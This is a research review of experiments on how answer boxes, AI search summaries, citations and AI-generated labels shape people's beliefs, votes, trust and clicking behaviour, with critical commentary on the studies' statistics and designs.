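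Choosing the top result is usually reasonable. It takes a few seconds, and a reader who dislikes the page can go back. The order is also somewhat informative, since Xu and colleagues found that Google's top results came from more credible sites than the first page as a whole. Top results may have less of an advantage in relevance, since Schultheiß and colleagues cite research in which people judged them only slightly more relevant than results much further down.

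Evidence that justifies opening a search result may not justify believing it, because opening a poor page about a drug only wastes a little time. A list of links lets people decide separately whether to open a page and whether to believe it. When an AI summary appears at the top of the page, they can read the answer without first choosing a source.

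## Answer boxes and AI summaries at the top of the page

An answer box differs from the first link in several ways besides its position, so an experiment that adds a box to a page can show that people follow its answer without showing why.

### What a box changes

Moving a link from fifth place to first changes only its position, while adding an answer box also changes how prominent and complete the text is and whether the search company seems to endorse it.

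The box normally sits above every link, and a border, bold type or large size draws the eye to it. It contains a complete answer, so someone who wants to know whether melatonin helps with jet lag can read it and stop. The extract under an ordinary link helps people decide whether to open the page, and it often breaks off before the point.

When a search engine boxes a single answer instead of listing ten links, it implies that it has settled the question. With an AI summary, the company has also written the answer itself. Readers have some reason to take this implied endorsement seriously if the company is more selective about what it boxes than about what it lists, but a border or large type alone is not evidence that the answer is correct.

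### Medical questions with a right answer

The early experiments used featured snippets. In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) asked 96 people in Britain whether four treatments work: antioxidants for female infertility, sealants for tooth decay, melatonin for jet lag, and traction for back pain. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials. The researchers picked these questions because most people in an earlier test were unsure of the answers.

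For each question, people gave an answer, rated the credibility of every result on a search page whose links they could not open, and then answered again. The page had four versions. One had ten ordinary results, and the other three had a featured snippet at the top that was correct, wrong, or the opposite of the person's first answer.

| Top of the page | Right before | Right after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
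|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 70% | 66% | 14 of 67 (21%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Correct box | 60% | 75% | 10 of 58 (17%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong box | 63% | 32% | 33 of 60 (55%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Box contradicting the person | 60% | 54% | 29 of 58 (50%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |

The counts in the last two columns follow from the published test statistics, which contain a mistake. The researchers' test cannot give a value above 96 for 96 people, but the article reports 225.73 for the wrong box. The published values fit exactly if the researchers entered each person ten times, once for every search result. When each person is counted once, the fall in accuracy after a wrong box is still far too large to be due to chance. The rise after a correct box is probably real (p = 0.03), and the small falls on the other two pages could easily be due to chance.

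Correct and wrong answer boxes changed people's answers at similar rates: 63% of the people who had been wrong switched after seeing a correct box, and 55% of those who had been right switched after seeing a wrong one. Accuracy fell by 30 points after wrong boxes but rose by only 15 after correct ones, because most people started with the right answer and there were more people to mislead than to correct.

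The same was true of the box that contradicted people, which persuaded 61% of them when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, a sensitivity (d') of only about 0.27. People contradicted by an AI switched much less often in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, but they had usually already formed their own judgement. The participants in Britain knew little about the treatments (they rated their familiarity between 1.8 and 3.0 out of 7), so in that respect they were more like people who search because they don't know the answer.

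People's average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 7 after they saw a wrong answer box, the same level it reached after a correct one. Of those who were initially unsure, 80% finished with the wrong answer after seeing a wrong box, compared with 34% after seeing ordinary results.

Boxes could still help people overall. If the final scores in the table held in general, a box would leave people better informed than ordinary results as long as it was right more than about 78% of the time. That threshold is probably too high, because people happened to already know more about the question they got with the ordinary page. Comparing changes in accuracy instead of final scores gives a threshold of about 58%. Both calculations count all mistakes as equally bad.

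People also rated the boxes as more credible, giving them an average of 7.8 on the 11-point scale, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary first result. Both were at the top of the page, so position cannot explain the gap, but the wording might. The researchers chose boxed passages that judges found useful for answering the question, while the ordinary extracts were general summaries of a page.

Boxes with wrong answers scored 8.5, while those with correct answers scored 6.8, barely more than the ordinary result. Bink and colleagues call this worrying, but the experiment had only one correct and one wrong passage for each treatment. The wrong passages may have scored higher because they were better written or came from more familiar sites, not because people find falsehoods more believable. The boxes made no clear difference to how accurately people judged the results on the page.

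### Opinions and votes

In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) tested 182 people, each on a topic with no agreed answer: school uniforms, intellectual property rights or whether obesity is a disease. None of them had a strong view on their topic. The box at the top of the page argued for one side, and the links below it alternated between the two sides.

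People who saw a supportive box moved 0.55 points towards agreement on a seven-point scale, and those who saw an opposing one moved 0.28 points away. The gap between the groups was 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for a few minutes of searching. The links worked, but only 17.6% of people clicked on any result, and about half of the clicks went to the page quoted in the box.

Some people also adopted the box's reasoning. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven types, such as moral, economic and practical. Of 99 people who had not already used the box's type of argument, 32 added it after searching. The researchers compare this 32% with the 14% expected by chance, but the 14% assumes that all seven types are equally likely. Some types suit a topic better than others, and the links on the page used them too.

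Many people explained their views thoughtfully, and some mentioned an argument they had never considered. It is sensible to change one's mind because of a new argument, but the search engine determines which one people see first. The experiment cannot show that the box itself mattered, because every page had one. An ordinary link in first place might have changed people's views just as much.

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, compared pages with and without an answer box. They ran three experiments in which a total of 1,736 Americans chose between candidates in past Australian elections. As in the earlier work on biased rankings, the researchers measured the relative increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate.

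In one experiment, 421 people used a made-up search engine called Kadoodle, whose higher-ranked results favoured one candidate. About half of them also saw a box above the links saying that candidate was the better one. Support for the candidate rose by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The answer box had more effect when the links below it were balanced. In an experiment with 177 people, links favouring each candidate alternated, and the box alone raised support by 38.6%. The likely reason is that a box adds little when the articles below it already favour the same candidate.

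A small change in opinion can produce a large change in votes. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average preference for the boxed candidate rose by only about 0.9 points. Ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were also favored the boxed candidate, but the researchers did not count those differences as significant. Participants had to choose between two candidates they didn't know, so a small change in preference could decide their vote.

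The remaining 1,138 people asked a simulated voice assistant questions and saw no search results. Hearing one biased answer raised support for the favoured candidate by 43.8%, and hearing six raised it by 65.8%. In one answer, the assistant said that a candidate wanted closer ties with the United States and that his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. Other participants heard the same answer with the names reversed. Americans who believed the answer had a reason to change their vote, so the result shows that they accepted the claim, not that they were careless. They could check it only against a short biography of each candidate.

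### Moving an AI summary down the page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested an AI summary in two positions, which none of the experiments above did. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who audited Google's summaries.) The participants were 2,004 American adults, recruited in April 2025 and chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation.

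Each person looked at a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. One group of about 400 people saw only these results. Four other groups, each about the same size, also saw an AI summary. Depending on the group, the summary described either benefits or harms and appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page.

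GPT-4o wrote the 100-word summaries using only the headlines and extracts of the 12 results. People who saw a summary therefore saw no facts that the control group didn't, but they saw one side's claims twice. They spent about as long on the page as the control group.

Afterwards, people rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. They also said how likely they were to use it and whether they supported restricting it. The table gives, in standard deviations, the shift towards the summary's side. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant on their own.

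| | Benefit summary, compared with none | Harm summary, compared with none | Benefit summary, top compared with middle | Harm summary, top compared with middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10* | 0.17 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09* | 0.21 | 0.08* | 0.11* |
| Policy support | 0.04* | 0.23 | −0.02* | 0.07* |

A shift of 0.25 standard deviations is modest. It would put the average person who saw a benefit summary ahead of about 60% of the control group, instead of 50%. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those about benefits had no clear effect on either.

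Placement mattered less than having a summary at all. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle moved attitudes a little further toward the view it presented. This effect was significant for both kinds of summary combined (p = 0.021) and for harm summaries alone, but placement had no reliable effect on intentions or policy support. The evidence for a placement effect is therefore fairly weak, especially since the analysis departed slightly from the preregistered plan.

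The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, its estimate for benefit summaries. The team chose groups of 400 to detect differences of 0.20 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 1,600 people per group.

Benefit summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic. That fits the medical experiment, in which unsure people were the easiest to sway. But people rated their knowledge after reading the page, which may have affected their ratings.

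The artificial conditions could have pushed the results in either direction. Participants could not click links, and the web addresses were invented, such as factcenter.com, so they could neither check a claim nor recognise a reliable source. With real links, some might have noticed the one-sidedness. On the other hand, participants had no personal stake in the answer, and someone deciding what to feed a child may read the summary more closely. Xu, Dash and colleagues say they have since run a study with clickable results, which was under review when they wrote.

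The researchers also told GPT-4o to describe only benefits or only harms. Google's summaries are not always so one-sided, though a third of those Grossman and colleagues collected on debate questions opened with a yes or a no. A balanced summary at the top of the page might not change average opinion. It could even help, since a person who reads only the first two or three links may see just one side.

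A changed attitude does not show over-reliance either. Some people became warier of raw milk after reading about dangerous bacteria, which brought them closer to health agencies' advice. The summary probably harmed those who became keener on raw milk, since they moved away from that advice.

### Belief moved, but rated trust did not

Xu, Dash and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the summary to be accurate. The answers were practically the same whether it appeared at the top or in the middle (p = 0.943). Placement also made no detectable difference to how useful people found the summary or whether they would turn such summaries off. A company that compared the two layouts using only a trust survey would miss the effect of placement on people's opinions of the topic.

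As with ordinary links, an answer at the top of the page can persuade more people simply because more people read it, even if its position doesn't make any reader trust it more.

The usefulness ratings also come only from people who noticed the summary and said they had read it, about 1,200 of the 1,608 who had one on their page. Those who read a summary in the middle of a page may be unusually thorough or unusually keen on AI.

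If about 1,200 people rated their trust, the experiment could have missed a difference of around 0.1 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect of placement on attitudes towards benefits. But it rules out a large rise in trust from placement at the top of the page.

People who said they trusted AI more in general were more influenced by benefit summaries, and harm summaries had more effect on their intentions and policy views. But *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found that biased AI search content had less influence on people who already trusted AI, and more on those who believed that machines are objective. Its experiment was about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Asking people how much they trust AI in general is therefore a poor way to predict who will be influenced.

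### Reading the summary first or second

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether reading order affects product ratings when everyone has to read everything, so that attention cannot explain any effect. They recruited 278 Americans and used four products from Amazon, which shows AI summaries of its customer reviews. Participants read the seller's description of a camera, dog leash, changing table or pack of bin bags, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. They rated the product after each step. The researchers edited the summaries so that each was clearly positive or clearly negative.

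An AI summary moved readers' opinion of the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had the same influence in either order. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, readers sided more with the reviews, and several said they trusted people over AI.

Negative summaries accounted for most of the advantage of being read first. When people read the summary first, a negative one lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. People had just read the seller's description, so most of them probably liked the product already and had little room to like it more.

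Wang and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. A simpler explanation is that a summary adds less once people have read reviews, while reviews still add many stories and details that the summary lacked. The experiment also measured the change in opinion immediately after each step, so the larger effect of reading the summary first may have faded once people read the reviews.

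On a real page, many people never get to the reviews. Someone who leaves after reading a negative summary will keep that first impression, even if the reviews would have changed it.

In this experiment too, what people called helpful did not always match what changed their ratings. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had changed their rating more. The opposite happened in only about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues infer from this that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. They may be right, but being helpful is not the same as being influential. If a summary puts someone off a camera and the reviews then explain what is wrong with it, the person can reasonably call the reviews more helpful.

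Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the searches of Americans who had installed a browser extension that hid AI Overviews from some of them. More than 80% of the summaries appeared above every ordinary result, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives a figure of more than 87% from the same experiment. Hiding a summary changed how often people clicked on links only when the summary would have appeared at the very top.

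People clicked on 0.68 outside links per search when Google's summary was lower on the page, compared with 0.32 when it was at the top. Some of that gap may reflect what they were searching for rather than the summary's position, because Google decides where each summary goes and may put it lower for different kinds of searches. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that only an experiment that assigned the positions at random could isolate the effect.

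### Position or a finished answer

Search engines could reduce the influence of wrong answers by moving answer boxes down the page if people follow the boxes mainly because they are at the top. This would help much less if people follow them mainly because they offer a short, finished answer.

The experiment on health topics suggests that the finished answer itself influences people more than its place at the top of the page. Its averages imply that a benefit summary moved attitudes by about 0.30 points in the middle of the page and 0.45 at the top. A harm summary moved them by about 0.27 and 0.53. Between half and two-thirds of the effect therefore remained when the summary was in the middle. The voice assistant result also supports this explanation, since the assistant changed votes without any page, border or ranking.

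Neither result isolates the effect of placement. A summary in the middle of the page still stood out from the links, and it repeated one side's claims, which might persuade people even if presented as a loose collection of facts. The voice assistant's answer had no position on a page, but it was the first thing people heard after the biographies, and nothing else competed with it.

The Amazon experiment is the best evidence that position matters. Everyone read the same summary, but it had about twice as much effect when it came first. When it came second, it still moved people by 0.4 points.

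On current evidence, an answer box's effect probably comes more from giving a finished answer than from being at the top of the page, at least for opinions on contested topics. For factual questions, it is unknown which matters more, because in the medical experiment the box always came first and the same wrong claim never appeared as an ordinary result at the top of the page.

The effect of the implied endorsement is even harder to isolate. Boxes on Kadoodle, an invented search engine, changed votes, so a box can persuade people without a famous company behind it, though a familiar name might add to the effect. A study could test the effect of endorsement by telling some participants that software picks the boxed text by matching it to the question, and others that an editor has checked it.

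Researchers could separate the effect of position from the effect of giving a finished answer by presenting one claim from one source in four ways. The claim would appear either as a finished answer or as facts from which a reader could work out the same answer, and each version would appear either at the top or in the middle of the page. Length and visual style would stay the same. If only position matters, both versions should persuade more people at the top, and the finished answer should do no better than the facts. If only the finished answer matters, it should persuade more people than the facts do, by about the same margin in both places.

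Some of the claims would need to be wrong, and the links should work, because a complete answer may persuade people partly by giving them no reason to open a link.

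## Citations, and whether readers check them

The links beside an AI summary let readers compare it with the pages it cites, but they can also make the summary look well researched to people who never open them. If readers use citations to check answers, citations should help them reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. If readers treat citations only as a sign of respectability, citations should make them accept more answers, right or wrong, regardless of the quality of the links.

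### How often people open the links

The best-known figures are in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which uses the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in only 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

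*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures because it uses the same panel and searches, so the two publications are one piece of evidence. The later paper adds a statistical model that accounts for each person's habits and for the length and wording of the search. The odds of a click on an ordinary result were still about half as high when the page had a summary, though the gap was smaller for longer searches. The model can't show that summaries caused the difference, because Google decides which searches get one.

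The 1% figure is probably too low. Pew's researchers ran the searches again in April to see what was on each page, and by then some summaries would have cited different sources. They also recorded at most three cited links per summary. They did not count clicks on sources missing from that record. Layout may matter too, since a phone may show no sources until the reader taps "Show more".

Agarwal and Sen's experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. It followed 1,065 American Chrome users for two weeks in early 2026 and used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from some of them. The main comparison is between 396 people who saw Google as usual and 374 whose AI Overviews were hidden. The other 295 got Google's conversational AI Mode for every search, and many of them dropped out.

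*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports revised results showing that when a summary appeared, clicks on unsponsored links to other websites fell by 39.8%, and searches without any such click rose by 34.5%. The click counts included clicks on the summary's own citations, so the citations did not make up for the loss.

In an earlier draft with slightly different totals, 28% of searches with a summary led to at least one click, about three times Pew's figure. That supports the suspicion that Pew missed some clicks, but the samples differ, and Pew also counted repeat visits to the same search page.

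Hiding the summaries made no measurable difference to how people rated their searches. Both groups gave about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, and over 95% of people in each group noticed no change to the page or were unsure. Agarwal and Sen report in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* that people who clicked through after seeing a summary were no more engaged with the websites they reached. But nobody tested whether people had found correct answers, so the summaries could have left them better or worse informed without their knowing it.

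### Why not clicking is weak evidence of trust

Most visits in Pew's data included no click on a result, even when the page had no summary. Some people who doubted a summary may also have gone straight to a site they already knew, which Pew recorded as leaving Google for another site.

Agarwal and Sen asked people at the start how much they trusted information from AI. Hiding the summaries raised clicks per search by 0.19 among people with lower trust and by 0.27 among those with higher trust, a difference that could easily be chance. The summaries therefore reduced clicking even among people who said they did not much trust AI. The effect differed more clearly by comfort with AI tools, as hiding the summaries raised clicks per search by 0.15 among less comfortable people and by 0.28 among more comfortable ones.

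To learn whether citations make people believe an answer, researchers have to vary the citations and ask about the answer.

### Good and bad references on the same answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. Each person read nine answers written by Google's AI. Five were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and the others covered inflation, jobs that AI might replace, adult vaccines and climate change. Each answer had the same wording for everyone.

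People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. People also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table compares each group with the 814 people who saw plain AI answers. Asterisks mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

| What people saw | People | Trust | Willingness to share |
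|---|---|---|---|
| The same text, labelled as ordinary search | 842 | +0.04* | +0.14 |
| AI answer with references | 785 | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with uncertainty highlighting | 817 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with feedback from other users | 857 | +0.02* | +0.02* |
| AI answer after an explanation of AI search | 812 | −0.01* | +0.01* |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but the evidence for this is weak. Their main analysis treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. When they reshuffled people among the groups at random, a gap in trust at least this large appeared 27% of the time. The evidence for a gap in willingness to share was stronger (p = 0.024). The ordinary search group also saw answers formatted as featured snippets, so the study compared two answer boxes rather than an AI summary and a list of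 links.

References raised trust by only 1.5% of the scale's range, and bad references raised it about as much as good ones. For seven of the nine questions, the researchers made a second version of the answer with one bad reference. The link was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person saw the bad version for three of these questions and the good version for the other four. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a bad reference, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

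This is good evidence that readers overlook a single bad link. It doesn't show that wholly fake references work as well as real ones, because any other links in the answer still worked. A fall of about 0.05 points, around half of what references had added, is also within the margin of error.

Google's own answer on how governments fight inflation wrongly included measures against deflation, such as higher government spending, and cited an article about deflation. It was one of only three answers for which references significantly raised trust.

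Few people seem to have checked the references closely. Those who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made about one extra click for every three answers. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, people checked at most about a third of the answers. Coming across a bad link in the first answer did not significantly reduce people's trust in that answer or in the answers as a whole. References raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who did not work in technology.

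The highlighting marked statements in green if Google had found similar content online, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. If each version appeared about half the time, the orange-only version accounts for nearly all of the average fall in trust. This is hard to reconcile with Li and Aral's conclusion that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence. Readers may also have been right to trust the orange-only answers less, because the researchers marked claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence.

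The feedback was a line giving the percentage of users who had found AI answers on the topic helpful. The researchers made up the percentage, picking a random number from 65 to 95 for positive feedback and from 5 to 35 for negative. Trust was 0.21 points lower with negative feedback, a larger difference than references made. The effects of positive and negative feedback roughly cancelled out in the group's average.

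The explanation was adapted from Google's account of how its AI search works and covered the tool's advantages and limitations. It had no effect on trust on average, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it.

### Random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant citations reduced trust. The 303 participants each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when participants hovered over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer, while others got addresses that belonged to other participants' questions.

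Accurate citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points below accurate ones, or about 0.13 points above no citations. Ding and colleagues say citations raised trust even when they were random, but a rough calculation suggests that 0.13-point difference could easily be due to chance. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

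Bad citations were easier to spot in this experiment than in Li and Aral's, which could explain why they lowered trust only in this one. Every citation here was random, so the address alone might show that an answer about mortgages cited a page about dog food. In Li and Aral's experiment, only one link was bad, and readers had to open it to find out. People may also have examined answers to their own questions more closely than answers to questions researchers had chosen.

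However, checking seems to explain only a small part of the drop. People pointed at a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. For those checks alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, each checked answer would have had to lose about 2.7 points. But when people checked a random citation, they still rated the answer 7.55 on average, not much below the 7.73 for answers with no citations. They also didn't trust later answers any less.

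Some of the drop may be due to chance. Only 87 people saw random citations, and the analysis counted each person's ten ratings as separate evidence, even though some people rate everything generously. People who checked the citations tended to give lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

Ding and colleagues suggest why citations might raise trust even if nobody opens them. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. On this view, an answer that readers could check deserves more trust than one they could not, whether or not they check it.

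Trusting citations without checking them is reasonable for an encyclopaedia, because thousands of people read the same article and some look up its references and report mistakes. It is less reasonable for an AI summary, which may change at the next search, so nobody may have checked the version on the screen. Links may not be much of a clue to accuracy either, since health summaries without them did about as well in the test by Agnoli and colleagues.

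### Sources on right and wrong answers

The experiment by Kim and colleagues can show whether citations help people catch errors, which trust scores cannot, because it varied the support in the same way for right and wrong answers. Each answer to its 12 difficult factual questions came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d' |
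|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 |

Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a means of checking should. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was still low on these deliberately hard questions.

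An AI summary usually contains some explanation already, so the second and fourth rows come closest to showing what its citations add. When an explanation was present, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by 2. Without an explanation, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, but the difference between the 6-point and 10-point drops could be due to chance.

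Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong. If 91% had been right and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged about 75% of answers correctly when shown both explanations and sources, 73% with explanations alone, 70% with sources alone and 63% with neither. Showing sources alone would then be better than showing both only if a wrong answer did more than about 7.5 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

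Most people did not use the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, while 45 did so every time they could. The answers people checked turned out as follows:

| | Opened a source | Did not open a source |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 37.0% | 24.2% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.57 | −0.03 |

People who opened a source were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people evidently can open a page without finding the sentence that contradicts the answer. They spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not.

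People also treated sources partly as a sign of respectability. When wrong answers came with sources but no explanation, people's confidence in their own final answer was 5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 when the wrong answers came with neither. Some people wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against the AI because it gave no sources. That was a mistake in this experiment, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to have sources.

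Readers could spot some wrong answers without opening a link, because the explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so part of this gap may come from the particular questions.

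### People who always check and people who never do

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people did not focus their checking on the answers most likely to be wrong, which would be the best use of limited time. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. They could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

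Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. Some checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others saw no need to check any. Some people still relied on the chatbot too much, and others too little, even though everyone could search the web. If people are no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, checking a tenth of the answers exposes at most about a tenth of the errors.

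The chatbot's manner also mattered. Participants who got a warm chatbot agreed with it more often when it was wrong than those who got a neutral one. A chatbot's persona can have a similar effect. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse. Unlike a citation, a friendly manner gives readers nothing to check, and it isn't evidence that an answer is right.

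People who checked answers with another AI system tended to get more questions right, but those who checked with ordinary web search did not. This comparison doesn't prove that asking a second AI works better, because people chose their own method.

Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. A reader who looks up a false claim may land on other pages that repeat it.

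### Putting the evidence beside the claim

Readers might check more if the evidence were already on the page. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of AI answers, one based on relevant sources and one that was poorly sourced or covered only part of the topic. People chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing the same pair with a list of supporting passages, passages linked to individual statements, or a note on how much of the topic each answer covered. Answers with no traceable source carried a notice that they had none.

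People preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw this information and in 165 afterwards. They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 27 of 100 comparisons with passages linked to individual statements, 23 with the plain list of passages, and 19 with the note on coverage, so the three did not differ by much.

The result is promising but comes from only 21 people, six of whom made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The notices also nearly told people which answer to choose. The worse answers were not necessarily false, so the experiment measured whether people preferred well-sourced answers, not whether they rejected wrong ones. All the added information was true, whereas in audits of Google's summaries, the cited pages fail to support between a tenth and two-fifths of claims.

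Some people ignored the sources or preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical. Several said sources did not matter for a question of taste, such as which Marvel film is best.

### Which citations expose errors

A citation exposes a wrong answer only if a reader opens it, the page contradicts the answer, and the reader notices the contradiction and believes the page. Suppose readers open a source for 10% of wrong answers, half of those pages contradict the answer, and half of the readers who open such a page change their minds. Citations would then correct 2.5% of the errors, and they might make other readers slightly more likely to believe the remaining errors.

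The best evidence is for working links to accurate, relevant pages, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of right ones in an experiment by Kim and colleagues. There is no comparable evidence for longer lists of links. Ding and colleagues found that people shown five citations were more likely to check at least one than people shown a single citation (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96), but a mouse is also more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers by accident.

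If the supporting passage appeared beside each claim, readers wouldn't have to click a link and search a long page. A notice that no source supports a claim would take readers even less effort. Both are worth testing on wrong answers, which Łajewska and Balog did not do.

Readers cannot detect an error in a source just by reading a passage from it, but those who saw that Google's report of Jake Paul's victory came from a satirical Facebook account might have recognised the joke.

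## AI labels and disclaimers

Unlike citations, the notices that companies put on AI answers give readers nothing to check. Researchers have tested three kinds. An AI label identifies the text as AI-generated. A disclaimer is an acknowledgment that the text may be wrong. A trustworthiness rating grades a whole system or product, for example with a green, yellow or red light.

A company usually attaches the same notice to every answer from a system. Readers who react only to the notice will therefore become more or less willing to accept all of the system's answers, right or wrong. Readers will get better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if the notice makes them read more closely or look something up.

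In the invented example, readers accepted 80% of the unknown company's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Suppose a notice made them slightly more reluctant to accept answers, but no better at telling right from wrong, so that they accepted 74% and 52%. Out of 1,000 answers, 910 of them right, they would reject about 55 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones. The notice would help them only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about eight times as much harm as accepting a right one did good.

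Notices can be more useful for comparing sources. An AI label shows which text is machine-written, which matters if that text differs in accuracy from the rest. A rating could help someone choose between two assistants.

### AI labels on accurate text

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested an AI label on 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied Amazon's review summaries.) In mid-2024, the participants read what looked like a BBC News article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Half of them saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT.

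The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. People who saw the label were also slightly less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much and were no more worried about misinformation in general.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt suspect algorithm aversion, but they did not design the experiment to test why the label had this effect. Unfamiliarity with generative AI seems to have played a part. The label lowered rated accuracy by only about 0.08 points among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, compared with about 0.24 among the rest. Many more people have used AI since 2024, so the effect may be smaller now.

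The steady support for the policy is weak evidence that labels do not reduce persuasion. All participants read the article and none gave an opinion beforehand, so the article may not have persuaded anyone.

In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans for their opinion on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes, before and after they read a message about it written by GPT-4o (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Some read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

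The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Adding an AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the results rule out a fall of more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the messages' effect. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were. This was not because people overlooked the AI label, since about 95% of those who saw it believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label.

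The wording of the label may have softened its effect. According to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), the label described the model as an expert trained in US policy, which is a recommendation as well as a disclosure. The messages also relied on evidence and logical argument, which readers can judge without knowing the author. Older people were an exception, finding the messages about three points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label.

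Neither experiment included false text. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages before showing them to participants. The results therefore show that a label has little or no negative effect on how people receive accurate text, but not whether it protects them from false claims.

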